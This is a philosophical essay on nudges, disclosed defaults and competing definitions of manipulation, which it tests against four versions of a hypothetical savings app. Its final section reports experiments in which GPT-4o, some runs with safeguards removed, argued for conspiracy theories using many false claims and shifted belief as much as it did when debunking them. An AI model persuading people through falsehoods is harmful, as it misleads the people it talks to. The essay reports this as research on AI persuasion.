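The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The crowd made some bumping unavoidable, but not this shove, so it does not excuse him. Similarly, an employer who has to set some default does not have to set the one that exploits people's inertia for the employer's benefit.

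The story refutes the argument, but it does not show that nudges are manipulative. Jones uses force, harms his rival and leaves him no way back onto the train, whereas an employee can leave a pension plan. Deliberate steering can also be considerate. If the train lurches and Jones has to fall on somebody, he does nothing wrong by aiming for a man in a padded coat instead of a toddler. The reasons for a choice and its effects both matter, and we can't infer either from the fact that some choice was necessary.

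Steering is also sometimes easier to avoid than the argument implies. A surgeon can give both the survival and the death rate, although one has to come first. An employer can leave every box unticked and ask new staff to choose. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats such a question as having no default if the wording is even-handed, but raises the worry that it is slightly coercive, because employees cannot do anything else until they answer. Under Wertheimer's test, this is a weak objection to a single short question, because it is acceptable to require an answer.

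The philosophers Sarah Buss and Harry Frankfurt offer a more general version of the defence. They argue that circumstances nobody chose shape people's desires all the time without stopping them from governing themselves, so an influence is no worse because a person designed it. Blumenthal-Barby answers with two patients who agree to surgery without knowing all the risks, one because the procedure is new and the other because the doctor withheld the information to get consent. Both are equally ignorant, but the doctor has imposed a will on the second patient that the patient would probably reject.

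In Blumenthal-Barby's account, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch take the strictest view, that any influence other than rational persuasion, including nudges, reduces people's control over their own deliberation. Supporters of nudging reply that they need not approve of every nudge, and that they too reject manipulation and demand transparency. If nudges must be transparent, it matters a great deal what happens when the people who set a default are open about it.

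Explaining an influence openly does not always settle how to judge it. Blumenthal-Barby imagines telling a patient why the surgeon spoke of survival rather than death. Two explanations could both be true of the same conversation and still draw different reactions. The patient may resent the wording if told that it was meant to make consent more likely, but may approve if told that the surgeon did not want to cause needless fear and thought the operation suited the patient's values.

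### Telling people about the default

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If defaults worked only when people were unaware of them, no default could meet Jacobs's awareness condition and still have an effect. Researchers have tested Bovens's idea mainly by showing some people a message about the default and comparing their choices with those of people who see the default alone.

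Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, asked people in a short, paid online questionnaire whether they would complete a longer version for no extra money. For some participants the longer version was already ticked. Others only imagined facing the question. In the largest study (1,322 people), some people in both the real and the imagined settings also read an explanation of the preselected answer. Participants rated their autonomy from 1 to 5, using statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself".

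| | No default | Default, no explanation | Default, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice, smaller study: chose longer version | 45% | 61% | Not tested |
| Real choice, largest study: chose longer version | 43.4% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Imagined choice, largest study: expected autonomy | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.69 |

In the largest study, the explained and unexplained defaults had almost identical results. This is only weak evidence that disclosure doesn't weaken a default, because neither differed reliably from having no default. Among participants who remembered how the question had looked, the unexplained default did work, with 61.6 per cent choosing the longer version against 45 per cent with no default, while the explained one did not. Wachner and colleagues advise caution here.

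In both of their studies of real choices, neither the default nor the explanation changed how autonomous people felt. People who only imagined the choice expected to feel less autonomous, but the difference was statistically reliable only when they had read the explanation. In the same team's *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, participants did not expect a message about what most people choose to threaten their autonomy, and found it less threatening than an open attempt to persuade them. What people expect to resent therefore does not fully match what philosophers worry about.

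Most other experiments have found that disclosure makes little difference to choices. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews them and describes one study in which disclosure weakened a default with real stakes. The share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent. Some studies found the opposite. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteering the information made people more likely to go along with a digital default.

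The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, which pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosing a nudge made it slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no reliable effect on how people saw the nudge or those behind it.

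Even the small gain from disclosure is doubtful. Bruns and colleagues tried several corrections for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Two put the effect slightly below zero, and another put it at 0.40. When they used only studies that also included a group with no nudge, the advantage of disclosure disappeared. The most pessimistic of these estimates allows for a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so disclosure could still weaken defaults, but the pooled data make it unlikely that defaults generally lose most of their effect when they are disclosed.

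Michaelsen raises a more basic problem: telling people about a default does not ensure that they understand it. In several studies, only about half the participants, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third noticed a preselected option without help (the "dark" condition), and almost 60 per cent noticed it when a message pointed it out (the "light" condition), so many people were still unaware of it and the two conditions differed less than their names suggest.

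Some of the messages also did more than disclose. One told participants that by accepting the default "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". People who depend on researchers for payment may take this as a request. The stakes were also mostly small, often a few minutes of unpaid work. About 88 per cent of the results in the meta-analysis concern defaults, and only two come from field experiments, both on food. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on getting office workers to stand at their desks, notes that nobody had studied disclosure in a real workplace, where many people encounter a pension default.

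So the claim that defaults work only when people are unaware of them looks false for small choices made online. We don't know whether defaults would work as well on people who fully understood them and had a month's savings at stake. Learning about a nudge afterwards may also matter more than being told at the time, since Michaelsen cites two studies in which people who found out later thought worse of those responsible.

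Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, distinguished knowing about a nudge from consenting to it. They asked 1,518 British citizens whether they consented to being nudged, then made donating to a charity of their choice the default for all of them. The default worked as well on those who had refused as on those who had consented. A default can evidently move people who object to it, so their compliance is no evidence that they would endorse the method. This is a reason not to answer Blumenthal-Barby's question about attitude by counting how many people comply.

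How to classify a disclosed default depends partly on why it still works. People may keep it out of inertia, because changing a setting takes effort even when they know about it. They may also read the default as advice. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which participants chose university courses in an imaginary scenario, and a preselection worked better when they learned that it came from the university administration. People respond to a reason, though a weak one, when they follow a default because a competent and honest adviser set it, but not when they keep it because the settings menu is tedious.

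### The projection and the preselected setting

Version A of the savings app, which shows users an accurate projection of their pension, persuades in the narrow sense if users save because of what the figures show. It also meets the demands of discourse ethics if its makers are sincere about their purpose. Brown's worry about selection still applies, because an accurate projection that shows only the pension can leave out the consideration that ought to decide the matter. Suppose a user has 1,000 euros to spare and owes 1,000 euros at 20 per cent interest. Putting the money into savings at 4 per cent earns 40 euros a year but leaves 200 euros of interest to pay, so the user is 160 euros a year worse off than if they had cleared the debt.

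Under Jacobs's definition, version A would not persuade this user, because saving is against the user's interests. It seems better to say that the app persuaded the user of something unwise, and to blame the omission. This separates how the app's method is described from how its results are judged, so a reviewer can check the method without knowing every user's finances.

In Version B, by contrast, users who never notice that the app has preselected saving have not come to believe anything, so nobody has persuaded them in the narrow sense. Their case also fails Jacobs's awareness condition, no matter how easy it is to switch saving off or how glad they are of the money later. The few who notice the setting and take it as sound advice come closer to being rationally persuaded.

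The makers could add a plain notice: "We have switched saving on, because most people keep whatever is already selected. Tap here to switch it off." This would bring version B much nearer to persuasion in the broad sense, and the experiments suggest that the number of savers need not fall much. But it would not reach everyone. If users noticed the preselection as often as the participants in Michaelsen's two examples did, about 40 in every 100 would still miss it. The app would then persuade some users and only steer the rest.

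The defender's fourth step fails for those 40 on either definition, because version B influences them without coercing or persuading them. Whether it also manipulates them depends on whether hidden influence is enough for manipulation, which theorists dispute.

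## Manipulation: the rival definitions

People use the word "manipulation" for guilt trips, nagging, flattery, threats to sulk, and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own judgement. A definition has to capture what these tactics share without also covering acts such as wearing a suit to an interview. Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) warns that this method relies on intuitions, and that the ones on record may be peculiar to philosophers in rich Western countries. A single awkward case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though most people can check ordinary cases, such as a teenager nagging for a phone, against their own experience.

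### Hidden influence

Version B's preselected setting affects many users who never notice it, so it makes sense to start with the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that P manipulates Q if and only if:

1. P intentionally influences Q's decision.
2. Q is unaware of the influence, and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.
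3. P does this by exploiting a weakness in the way Q decides.

Most people share some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, while others are specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report about internal Facebook documents, which alleged that the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. If an advertiser did use it, a teenager would see an ordinary advertisement for skin cream and could not know that it had appeared because they were feeling low.

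The definition also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, because a robber needs the victim to know about the gun, while a manipulator, on this view, needs the target not to notice the influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, considers this the view's greatest strength. If manipulation and coercion differed only in how much they reduce people's control over what they do, with coercion reducing it more, we would have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

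Klenk nevertheless rejects the definition, because some manipulation is open. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father, Mike, who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know what he is doing and give in anyway. Klenk adds the online case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

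Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Someone who often tempts or shames people openly is a manipulative person, but strictly speaking has not manipulated anyone who saw through it. Their reason is that people can take a known influence into account when they decide. This answer works for a car buyer who recognises a salesman's flattery and discounts it. It is less convincing for Janice, whose knowledge did not help her discount the guilt, and it does not fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything.

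Klenk also objects that if manipulation ends when it is discovered, whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depends partly on the buyer's alertness or luck. Victims might then seem partly to blame, and governments might train the public instead of restraining companies. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would deal with the case of the alert buyer, though not with that of the teenager. Klenk says Susser and colleagues reject this definition, but their position is less clear than that, since they call "attempted covertness" central and require actual concealment only for success.

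Influence may also be hidden without being manipulative. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation and whose influence the patient does not notice, yet the nurse manipulates nobody. This example refutes the claim that all unnoticed influence is manipulation. It does not refute the full definition, which also requires exploiting a weakness in the person's decision-making, because the nurse exploits no such weakness.

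Version B comes closer to meeting the full definition, because it relies on inertia. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what has to be hidden. A user can see the ticked box but may not realise that the tick is the reason they are saving. Susser and colleagues consider it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers by putting healthy food at eye level, though anyone can see where the food is. They seem to mean that the effect on the decision must be hidden, and on that reading version B probably manipulates the users who never think about the setting.

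A variant of this view requires only that manipulators hide their intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. This variant fits Mike, who talks about danger when his real objection is the expense. It still does not fit the teenager, who obviously wants a phone. Whitfield's version doesn't help much here, because nagging can work even when nobody could plausibly deny its purpose.

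### Trickery

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Othello thinks hard about Iago's hints, so the influence does not bypass his reasoning. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's aim. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. As Barnhill summarises the definition, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks apply to them. Iago meets this definition because he wants Othello to believe something false and to feel a jealousy that Iago knows is groundless.

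This view explains why some appeals to emotion are not manipulative. Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" when someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. Pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets would also be counselling if the health agency believes that smokers underrate the danger and that the fright corrects this, but manipulation if the agency wants smokers to be more afraid than the danger warrants.

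Barnhill supports the view with pairs of similar cases. In one pair, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will like the smell, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window for the same purpose. She thinks only the house seller manipulates, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good enough reason to buy a cookie. The philosopher Claudia Mills proposed a narrower definition, under which manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that the house seller doesn't offer the buyers a reason at all.

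Barnhill also thinks Noggle's definition covers too much. If Mike secretly gave Janice ecstasy to make her agreeable, he would be drugging her, not manipulating her, so Barnhill requires a direct influence on beliefs, desires or emotions. She excludes plain lies and intimidation too, though she admits she has no principled reason to. Finally, she adds that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that are typically against their interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances. She adds this because of an invented case in which an adviser tells a president that a war would help him win re-election. The adviser stirs up excessive self-interest, but Barnhill regards this as frank advice.

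Barnhill's last change does not excuse version D, which sends messages when users seem anxious, even though a frightened saver may end up richer. Her condition concerns the way people fall short, not how things turn out for them. In another of her examples, a nurse manipulates a heart patient into taking medicine that is good for him. Deciding about money while anxious is typically against a person's interests.

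Theorists also disagree about whose standards count. In Barnhill's conference draft, Mike thinks the guilt he causes is excessive. In the published version that Klenk quotes, he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, only the first Mike is manipulative. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, by which the second Mike is also manipulative if the guilt is in fact unwarranted. The makers of version D might sincerely believe everybody should be terrified of poverty in old age. A reviewer applying Noggle's definition would need to know what the makers believe, while one applying Hanna's would need to know how much fear is warranted.

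The trickery view has trouble explaining how nagging manipulates people. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs, and irritation is a fitting response to being nagged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Cholbi has suggested that wearing down people's resistance can lead them to form faulty *intentions*, ones that do not reflect their considered values. This would extend the view to the parent, and also to users of version C who want to stop saving but give up after the fourth of its six screens.

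### Pressure short of coercion

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and take nagging as a central case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but feels intimidated, wants a good relationship with the doctor, and agrees. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

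On this view, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts a great deal, and manipulation lies between them. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver place the boundary between manipulation and coercion where the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist. The pressure from a doctor's bad mood is well below that boundary.

Manipulation does not always involve pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and a seller can do the same to someone viewing a house by filling it with the smell of cookies. Most supporters of the pressure view accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Faden and Beauchamp themselves also recognised psychological manipulation, which changes people through mental processes other than understanding.

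Even this weaker claim is doubtful. In Barnhill's example, two shoppers grab the same ten-dollar coat, and one says angrily, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect to be hurt but lets go. This is bullying, and it seems odd to call it manipulation. A small charge for plastic bags also puts pressure on shoppers, but few people would say it manipulates them.

Joel Rudinow (1978) answered this kind of objection by adding the condition that pressure is manipulative only when one person directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other unable to resist. One of his examples, which Barnhill discusses, is a man whose wife seduces him to keep him home from his weekly poker game. When he accuses her of manipulating him, she admits it. She does not deceive him or hide what she is doing, but she plays on a desire commonly regarded as a weakness.

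Rudinow's final definition covers either deception or playing on a weakness. It takes in more cases than either condition would alone, but it doesn't explain why a liar and a nagging teenager are doing the same kind of thing.

### Interfering with reasons, or not caring about them

Barnhill's example of a flirtatious nurse suggests what they might have in common. A man refuses his heart medicine until the nurse asks, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. He can see that she is flirting, he doesn't have to believe anything false, and she is hardly putting pressure on him. But although his heart condition gives him an excellent reason to take the medicine, he takes it because of the flirting.

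Massimo Renzo's definition fits this case. He holds that a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's attempts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The person keeps reasoning, and the manipulator uses that reasoning. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even though the target's reasoning may be perfectly sound.

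The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" can mean several things, and that the view is hard to assess until its supporters say which they mean. For example, the user of version A who would do better to pay off an expensive debt than to save may not realise it. Their reasons as they see them then favour saving, while the facts favour repayment. Version A's pension projection helps them follow the reasons they see, but may lead them away from the reasons the facts give them.

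Renzo's supporters could reply that the makers manipulate this user only if they leave out the debt in order to mislead. That seems right, but it leaves a large gap, because a company may want neither to mislead nor to inform anyone and may simply use whichever message brings in the most savers.

Klenk's own definition is aimed at this sort of indifference. Klenk holds that P acts manipulatively towards Q if and only if:

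1. P aims to get Q to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. P disregards whether the method reveals to Q any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar wants to communicate something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Iago plans with great care, but he is careless in Klenk's sense because he doesn't mind whether Othello has good reasons for jealousy, as long as the jealousy serves his purpose. The advertisers who keep showing Zaire baby products are careless in the same way, and her knowing about them doesn't change that.

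Klenk's definition covers many people. Parents often get small children to put on their coats by whatever means work, and governments that set defaults may not mind whether the defaults teach anyone anything. Klenk accepts that both act manipulatively and replies that saying so is not yet a criticism, since manipulation is often permissible. This is consistent, but in everyday use "manipulative" is usually an accusation. If it also applies to these parents, a reviewer who finds that a product is manipulative has learned little about whether anything is wrong with it.

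The definition also depends on why P chose a method. Suppose a bank shows its customers an accurate pension projection only because, in a trial, it brought in more deposits than a photograph of a beach. The bank would have used the photograph if that had worked better, so it acts manipulatively in Klenk's sense. But the bank has given its customers good evidence, and those who weigh it and decide to save have used it well.

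Klenk can answer this, because the 2022 chapter distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. In the chapter, behaviour counts as manipulated only if an injustice, such as a violation of someone's rights, explains it. On that view, the bank may act manipulatively without its customers' decisions being manipulated. The distinction also lets Klenk say that people can be manipulated by a technology whether or not it has intentions.

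### One account for both nagging and tricks

Noggle later tried to cover both nagging and trickery with one definition. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their better judgement. His 2025 book develops this into the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Othello's mistake is to adopt a false belief and an unwarranted emotion. A parent who thinks the child should not have a phone, but buys one to stop the nagging, makes the mistake of acting against that judgement.

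This explains the "or" that Rudinow left unexplained. It also produces sensible results for the poker player, who gives in to temptation, and for the plastic bag charge, since someone who decides a bag is not worth the money has made no mistake.

It fits Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient less well. If a good relationship with the doctor matters more to the patient than avoiding an unnecessary pill, taking the pill is a reasonable choice. Someone who gives up an evening out because a friend has threatened to sulk may correctly judge that the friendship matters more. Neither person acts akratically, yet both cases are commonly counted as manipulation. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the claim about akrasia may not convince everyone, and cites the philosopher Shlomo Cohen as a critic.

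Noggle could say that the patient gives too much weight to the doctor's displeasure, which would be a faulty emotion. That is plausible for someone who is intimidated, but less so for the friend, who may understand the situation perfectly. He could also say that the sulking friend is driving a hard bargain rather than manipulating anyone. This would save his account, but he would have to give up one of the standard examples of manipulation. Noggle and Cohen have since debated each other's theories in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

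### A cluster of features

Cohen thinks the search for a definition has failed because there is none to find. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that it has a set of typical features, none of which every case must have. The more of them an influence has, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation. There are ten:

- what kind of intention the influencer has;
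- how intense that intention is;
- whether the influence gets into the target's head;
- whether it exploits a psychological vulnerability;
- whether it bypasses or subverts rational control;
- whether it lacks transparency;
- how it affects the target;
- whether it is for the influencer's own sake;
- whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan;
- how little people expect to be influenced in that setting.

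The last feature fits Blumenthal-Barby's point that people expect different things from shopkeepers and doctors. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, also doubts that reviewers could sort influences by first separating argument from everything else, arguing that rational persuasion and other influence are often inseparable. A patient, for example, hears the evidence in the doctor's calm voice and may respond to both.

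The drawback is that two people could agree about all ten features of an app and still disagree about whether it manipulates. Jongepier and Klenk reply, borrowing from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists can study mountains even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one. This is a fair defence of using the word "manipulation" for clear cases. It is less helpful to someone who has to approve or reject a borderline app, particularly if its makers know which features reviewers look for and avoid the most obvious ones.

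Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if all cases of manipulation share no common feature, there may be no single moral reason against all of them. Cohen accepts this in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* and holds that some manipulation is not even partly wrong.

Barnhill and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein take a more practical approach. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many purposes, people should identify the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein also denies that there is a single definition, but offers a working one, under which manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice".

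Klenk criticised an earlier version of Sunstein's definition, which asked whether an influence *sufficiently* engages people's capacity to reflect. Much harmless influence doesn't try to make anyone reflect, and deciding how much engagement is sufficient already requires a theory of appropriate influence. The newer wording has a similar problem, because people who disagree about manipulation will often disagree about respect too.

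Barnhill's advice avoids this problem. Two reviewers may never agree on whether version C manipulates its users, but both can establish that switching saving off takes six screens, that switching it on takes fewer, and that the extra screens have no other purpose. They can then argue about whether that is acceptable. But they have to make the argument separately for every feature, without the disapproval that the word "manipulation" usually brings.

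### The savings app under each definition

The table compares the four versions of the savings app. It assumes that the makers of version A chose the projection because it shows users something they have reason to consider, and that nothing in version B explains the default.

| Definition | A: accurate projection | B: saving preselected | C: six screens to leave | D: messages timed to anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
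| Hidden influence | No | Probably, if users don't realise that the default is why they save | No: those whom the screens stop can see them | Yes: users can't easily tell why a message works or why it came then |
| Trickery | No | Mostly no: unaware users form no faulty belief or emotion | No, unless the screens mislead or faulty intentions count | Yes, if it produces more fear than the facts warrant |
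| Pressure | No | No: leaving costs nothing | Yes, for users who try to leave | Only if the messages nag or shame |
| Interference with reasons | No | Disputed: inertia works whatever a user's reasons are | Yes: the screens stop people who have reason to leave | Yes: even users who should save may do so for the wrong reason |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes, unless the makers mean the default as advice | Yes: tedium reveals no reason to save | Yes: the system selects whatever works |
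| Induced mistake | No | Only for users who mean to switch it off but never do | Yes, for users who give up against their better judgement | Yes, if it produces unwarranted fear or akratic choices |
| Cluster of features | Far from a typical case | Borderline | Borderline | Close to a typical case |

Version A is not manipulative on any of these definitions, but only because of the assumption about its makers. If they had chosen the projection for its effect alone, they would have acted manipulatively on Klenk's definition. If they had left out users' debts to keep attention on the pension, they would also have acted manipulatively on Noggle's and Renzo's definitions.

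Gorin and Renzo may disagree about version B. A default keeps people saving whether or not they have reason to, so a maker who chose it for that purpose has deliberately chosen an influence that does not track reasons. That seems to meet Gorin's definition. Renzo's definition requires interference with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, and a user who never thinks about saving makes no such effort. If the makers chose the default to stop users from thinking about saving, however, the case would be closer to Renzo's definition.

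Most users of version C never see the six screens, so the verdicts on that version apply only to the minority who try to leave. Under the Mistake Account, the verdict also depends on why a user stays. Someone who decides at the fourth screen that leaving isn't worth another two minutes makes no mistake, but someone who gives up out of weariness while still thinking it is worth it does.

A hidden intention could change the verdict on version C. If the makers label the extra screens "security checks" when their purpose is to keep people saving, Belohrad and Whitfield would have grounds to object. The screens might also leave users with a false belief, which would be grounds for objection under the trickery view. Neither objection applies if the app tells users, "We make leaving slow because we want you to stay." Both designs would apply the same pressure, so the verdict under the pressure view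 would be the same.

The pressure view is the most favourable to version D, because a user may lose nothing by refusing a friendly message that arrives at an anxious moment, and can close it with one tap. On nearly every other definition, version D is manipulative, or would be if it produced unwarranted fear. But if the system learned that one user responds best to a calm and accurate chart, and sent it when that user had time to read it, then on the trickery view version D would be much like version A for that user. Klenk's definition would still count against the makers, because they would have let the system send something else if that had worked better.

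### Neither coercion nor persuasion

The defender's fourth step is that influence which does not coerce is persuasion. This has already failed for the users of version B who never notice the setting. It also fails for version D if the messages work by reaching users when they are too anxious to weigh them. That influence is not persuasion in the narrow sense, nor in Jacobs's broad sense, since the broad sense requires users to know how the influence works and here they do not.

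The step would still be doubtful if the defender amended it to say that influence which does not coerce is either persuasion or manipulation. On the trickery view, version B usually doesn't manipulate its unaware users either. It affects what they do, much as slow music in a shop may make customers stay longer. For the same reason, a critic can't show that a system manipulates just by showing that it neither coerces nor persuades.

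The definitions also differ in what they imply about how manipulation feels. If manipulation is pressure, feeling pushed is a natural sign of it. The doctor's pressure works largely by making it unpleasant for the patient to refuse. A survey about felt pressure could therefore detect some manipulation of this kind, though a patient might describe the same experience as respect for the doctor.

No other definition makes felt pressure a general sign of manipulation. Othello feels jealous and thinks he is responding to what his wife has done, and the house buyer feels at home. On the Mistake Account, nagging may feel like pressure, but a successful trick usually does not. Klenk's definition concerns what the manipulator cares about, which the target may be unable to feel.

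If manipulation is hidden influence, we would expect people to feel no pressure when it succeeds. Someone who doesn't know that the app sent a message because they were anxious has no reason to report that its timing pushed them. The 95 in 100 users of version D who say they felt no pressure may therefore be telling the truth even if the app manipulates them.

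## What high effectiveness shows

The critic infers from a system's success rate that it controls its users. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Nearly everyone who uses the system does what it aims at.
2. If nearly everyone does what a system aims at, hardly anyone could have resisted it.
3. A system that hardly anyone can resist controls its users.
4. So the system controls its users.

The first step concerns compliance, the share of users who do what the system is designed to get them to do. Effectiveness is how much the system changes that share. The savings app raises the number of savers in every 100 users by 50, to 80, so a critic who treats all 80 as under its control includes 30 whose behaviour it probably did not change.

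### The fire-exit sign

When an alarm sounds in an office, nearly everyone heads for the door under the exit sign. Anyone could ignore the sign, and someone who knows a nearer staircase will probably take it. The others follow the sign because they want to get out and have good reason to think it points the right way. The second step of the critic's argument is therefore false as a general claim.

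The bioethicist Yashar Saghai, in his work on nudges, calls an influence resistible if a person who wanted to could easily notice it and decline it. Compliance rates record what people did, so they don't show whether people could easily have declined. To find out how resistible a system is, a reviewer has to look at people who want to do something other than what it encourages.

Suppose 20 in every 100 users of version B, which preselects saving, try to switch saving off, and all 20 succeed. In version C, which makes users go through six screens to switch it off, 30 try and 10 of them give up. Both versions end up with 80 savers, but a third of the users who wanted to stop saving in version C did not manage it.

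The critic can reply that people in a burning building all want the same thing, whereas savers have different incomes and plans. This is a better argument, because a uniform response from people with different reasons needs an explanation, but control is only one possible explanation. If most users wrongly believed that the state pension would cover their rent, an accurate projection could lead many of them to the same choice despite their differences.

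An influence can be easy to resist and still be illegitimate. A used-car seller who lies about the mileage wrongs the buyer, even if the buyer can easily walk away. The critic is wrong to infer control from compliance, but a system that users can resist may still deceive them.

### Changing minds with facts

Whether accurate information can change many people's minds is an empirical question. Conspiracy theories are a hard test because many psychologists expected facts to have almost no effect on believers. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) summarises their view that such beliefs meet psychological needs and support group loyalties, and that believers therefore ignore evidence against them.

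Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that answered each person's own arguments. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. The conversations took less than eight and a half minutes on average. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports that they left more than a quarter of participants uncertain about the theory.

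The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange that shows how the method works, with the model answering a participant's specific reason for a belief. The participant argued that burning jet fuel was not hot enough to melt the steel girders of the World Trade Center. The model agreed, then explained that steel doesn't have to melt to fail, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius.

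A success like this could have come from something other than the evidence, such as flattery or the authority of a machine. A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants. The effect survived when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, another experiment, with 955 participants, found that the effect also held when people thought they were talking to a human.

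These conversations come close to rational persuasion, and they worked on beliefs that were thought to resist it. MIT Sloan quotes Pennycook as saying that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it bears on what people actually believe. So the critic cannot assume that a system must bypass people's reasoning to change their minds. But a drop of 20 per cent is well short of near-universal agreement, so the experiments don't show that facts alone could produce a success rate like the savings app's.

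### The same method in the service of falsehood

If accurate argument were much more effective than misleading argument, a high success rate would be some evidence that a system argues accurately. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested whether accurate argument has this advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a conversation in which the AI argued either against the theory or for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

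The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the first, the researchers removed the model's safeguards. For the second they used the standard model, and for the third they told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. An AI system with internet access then checked the model's claims.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued against | Change in belief when it argued for | Clearly false claims when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
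|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 4.0% | 5.9% |

In the second study, the share of the model's claims that were false was about five times as large when it promoted the theories, yet it changed people's opinions about as much. Someone who knew only that a chatbot had shifted opinion by 12 points could not have told whether it was promoting the theories or arguing against them. Participants in the first study rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative.

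The third study suggests that the model relied heavily on falsehoods to promote the theories. Telling it to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them, but made little difference to how well it debunked them. It could still raise belief by 4.6 points, although the fact-checking system classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The false claims that remained may explain part of this increase. The rest may be due to selective use of true claims, as when a doctor tells a patient only the true things that favour one treatment.

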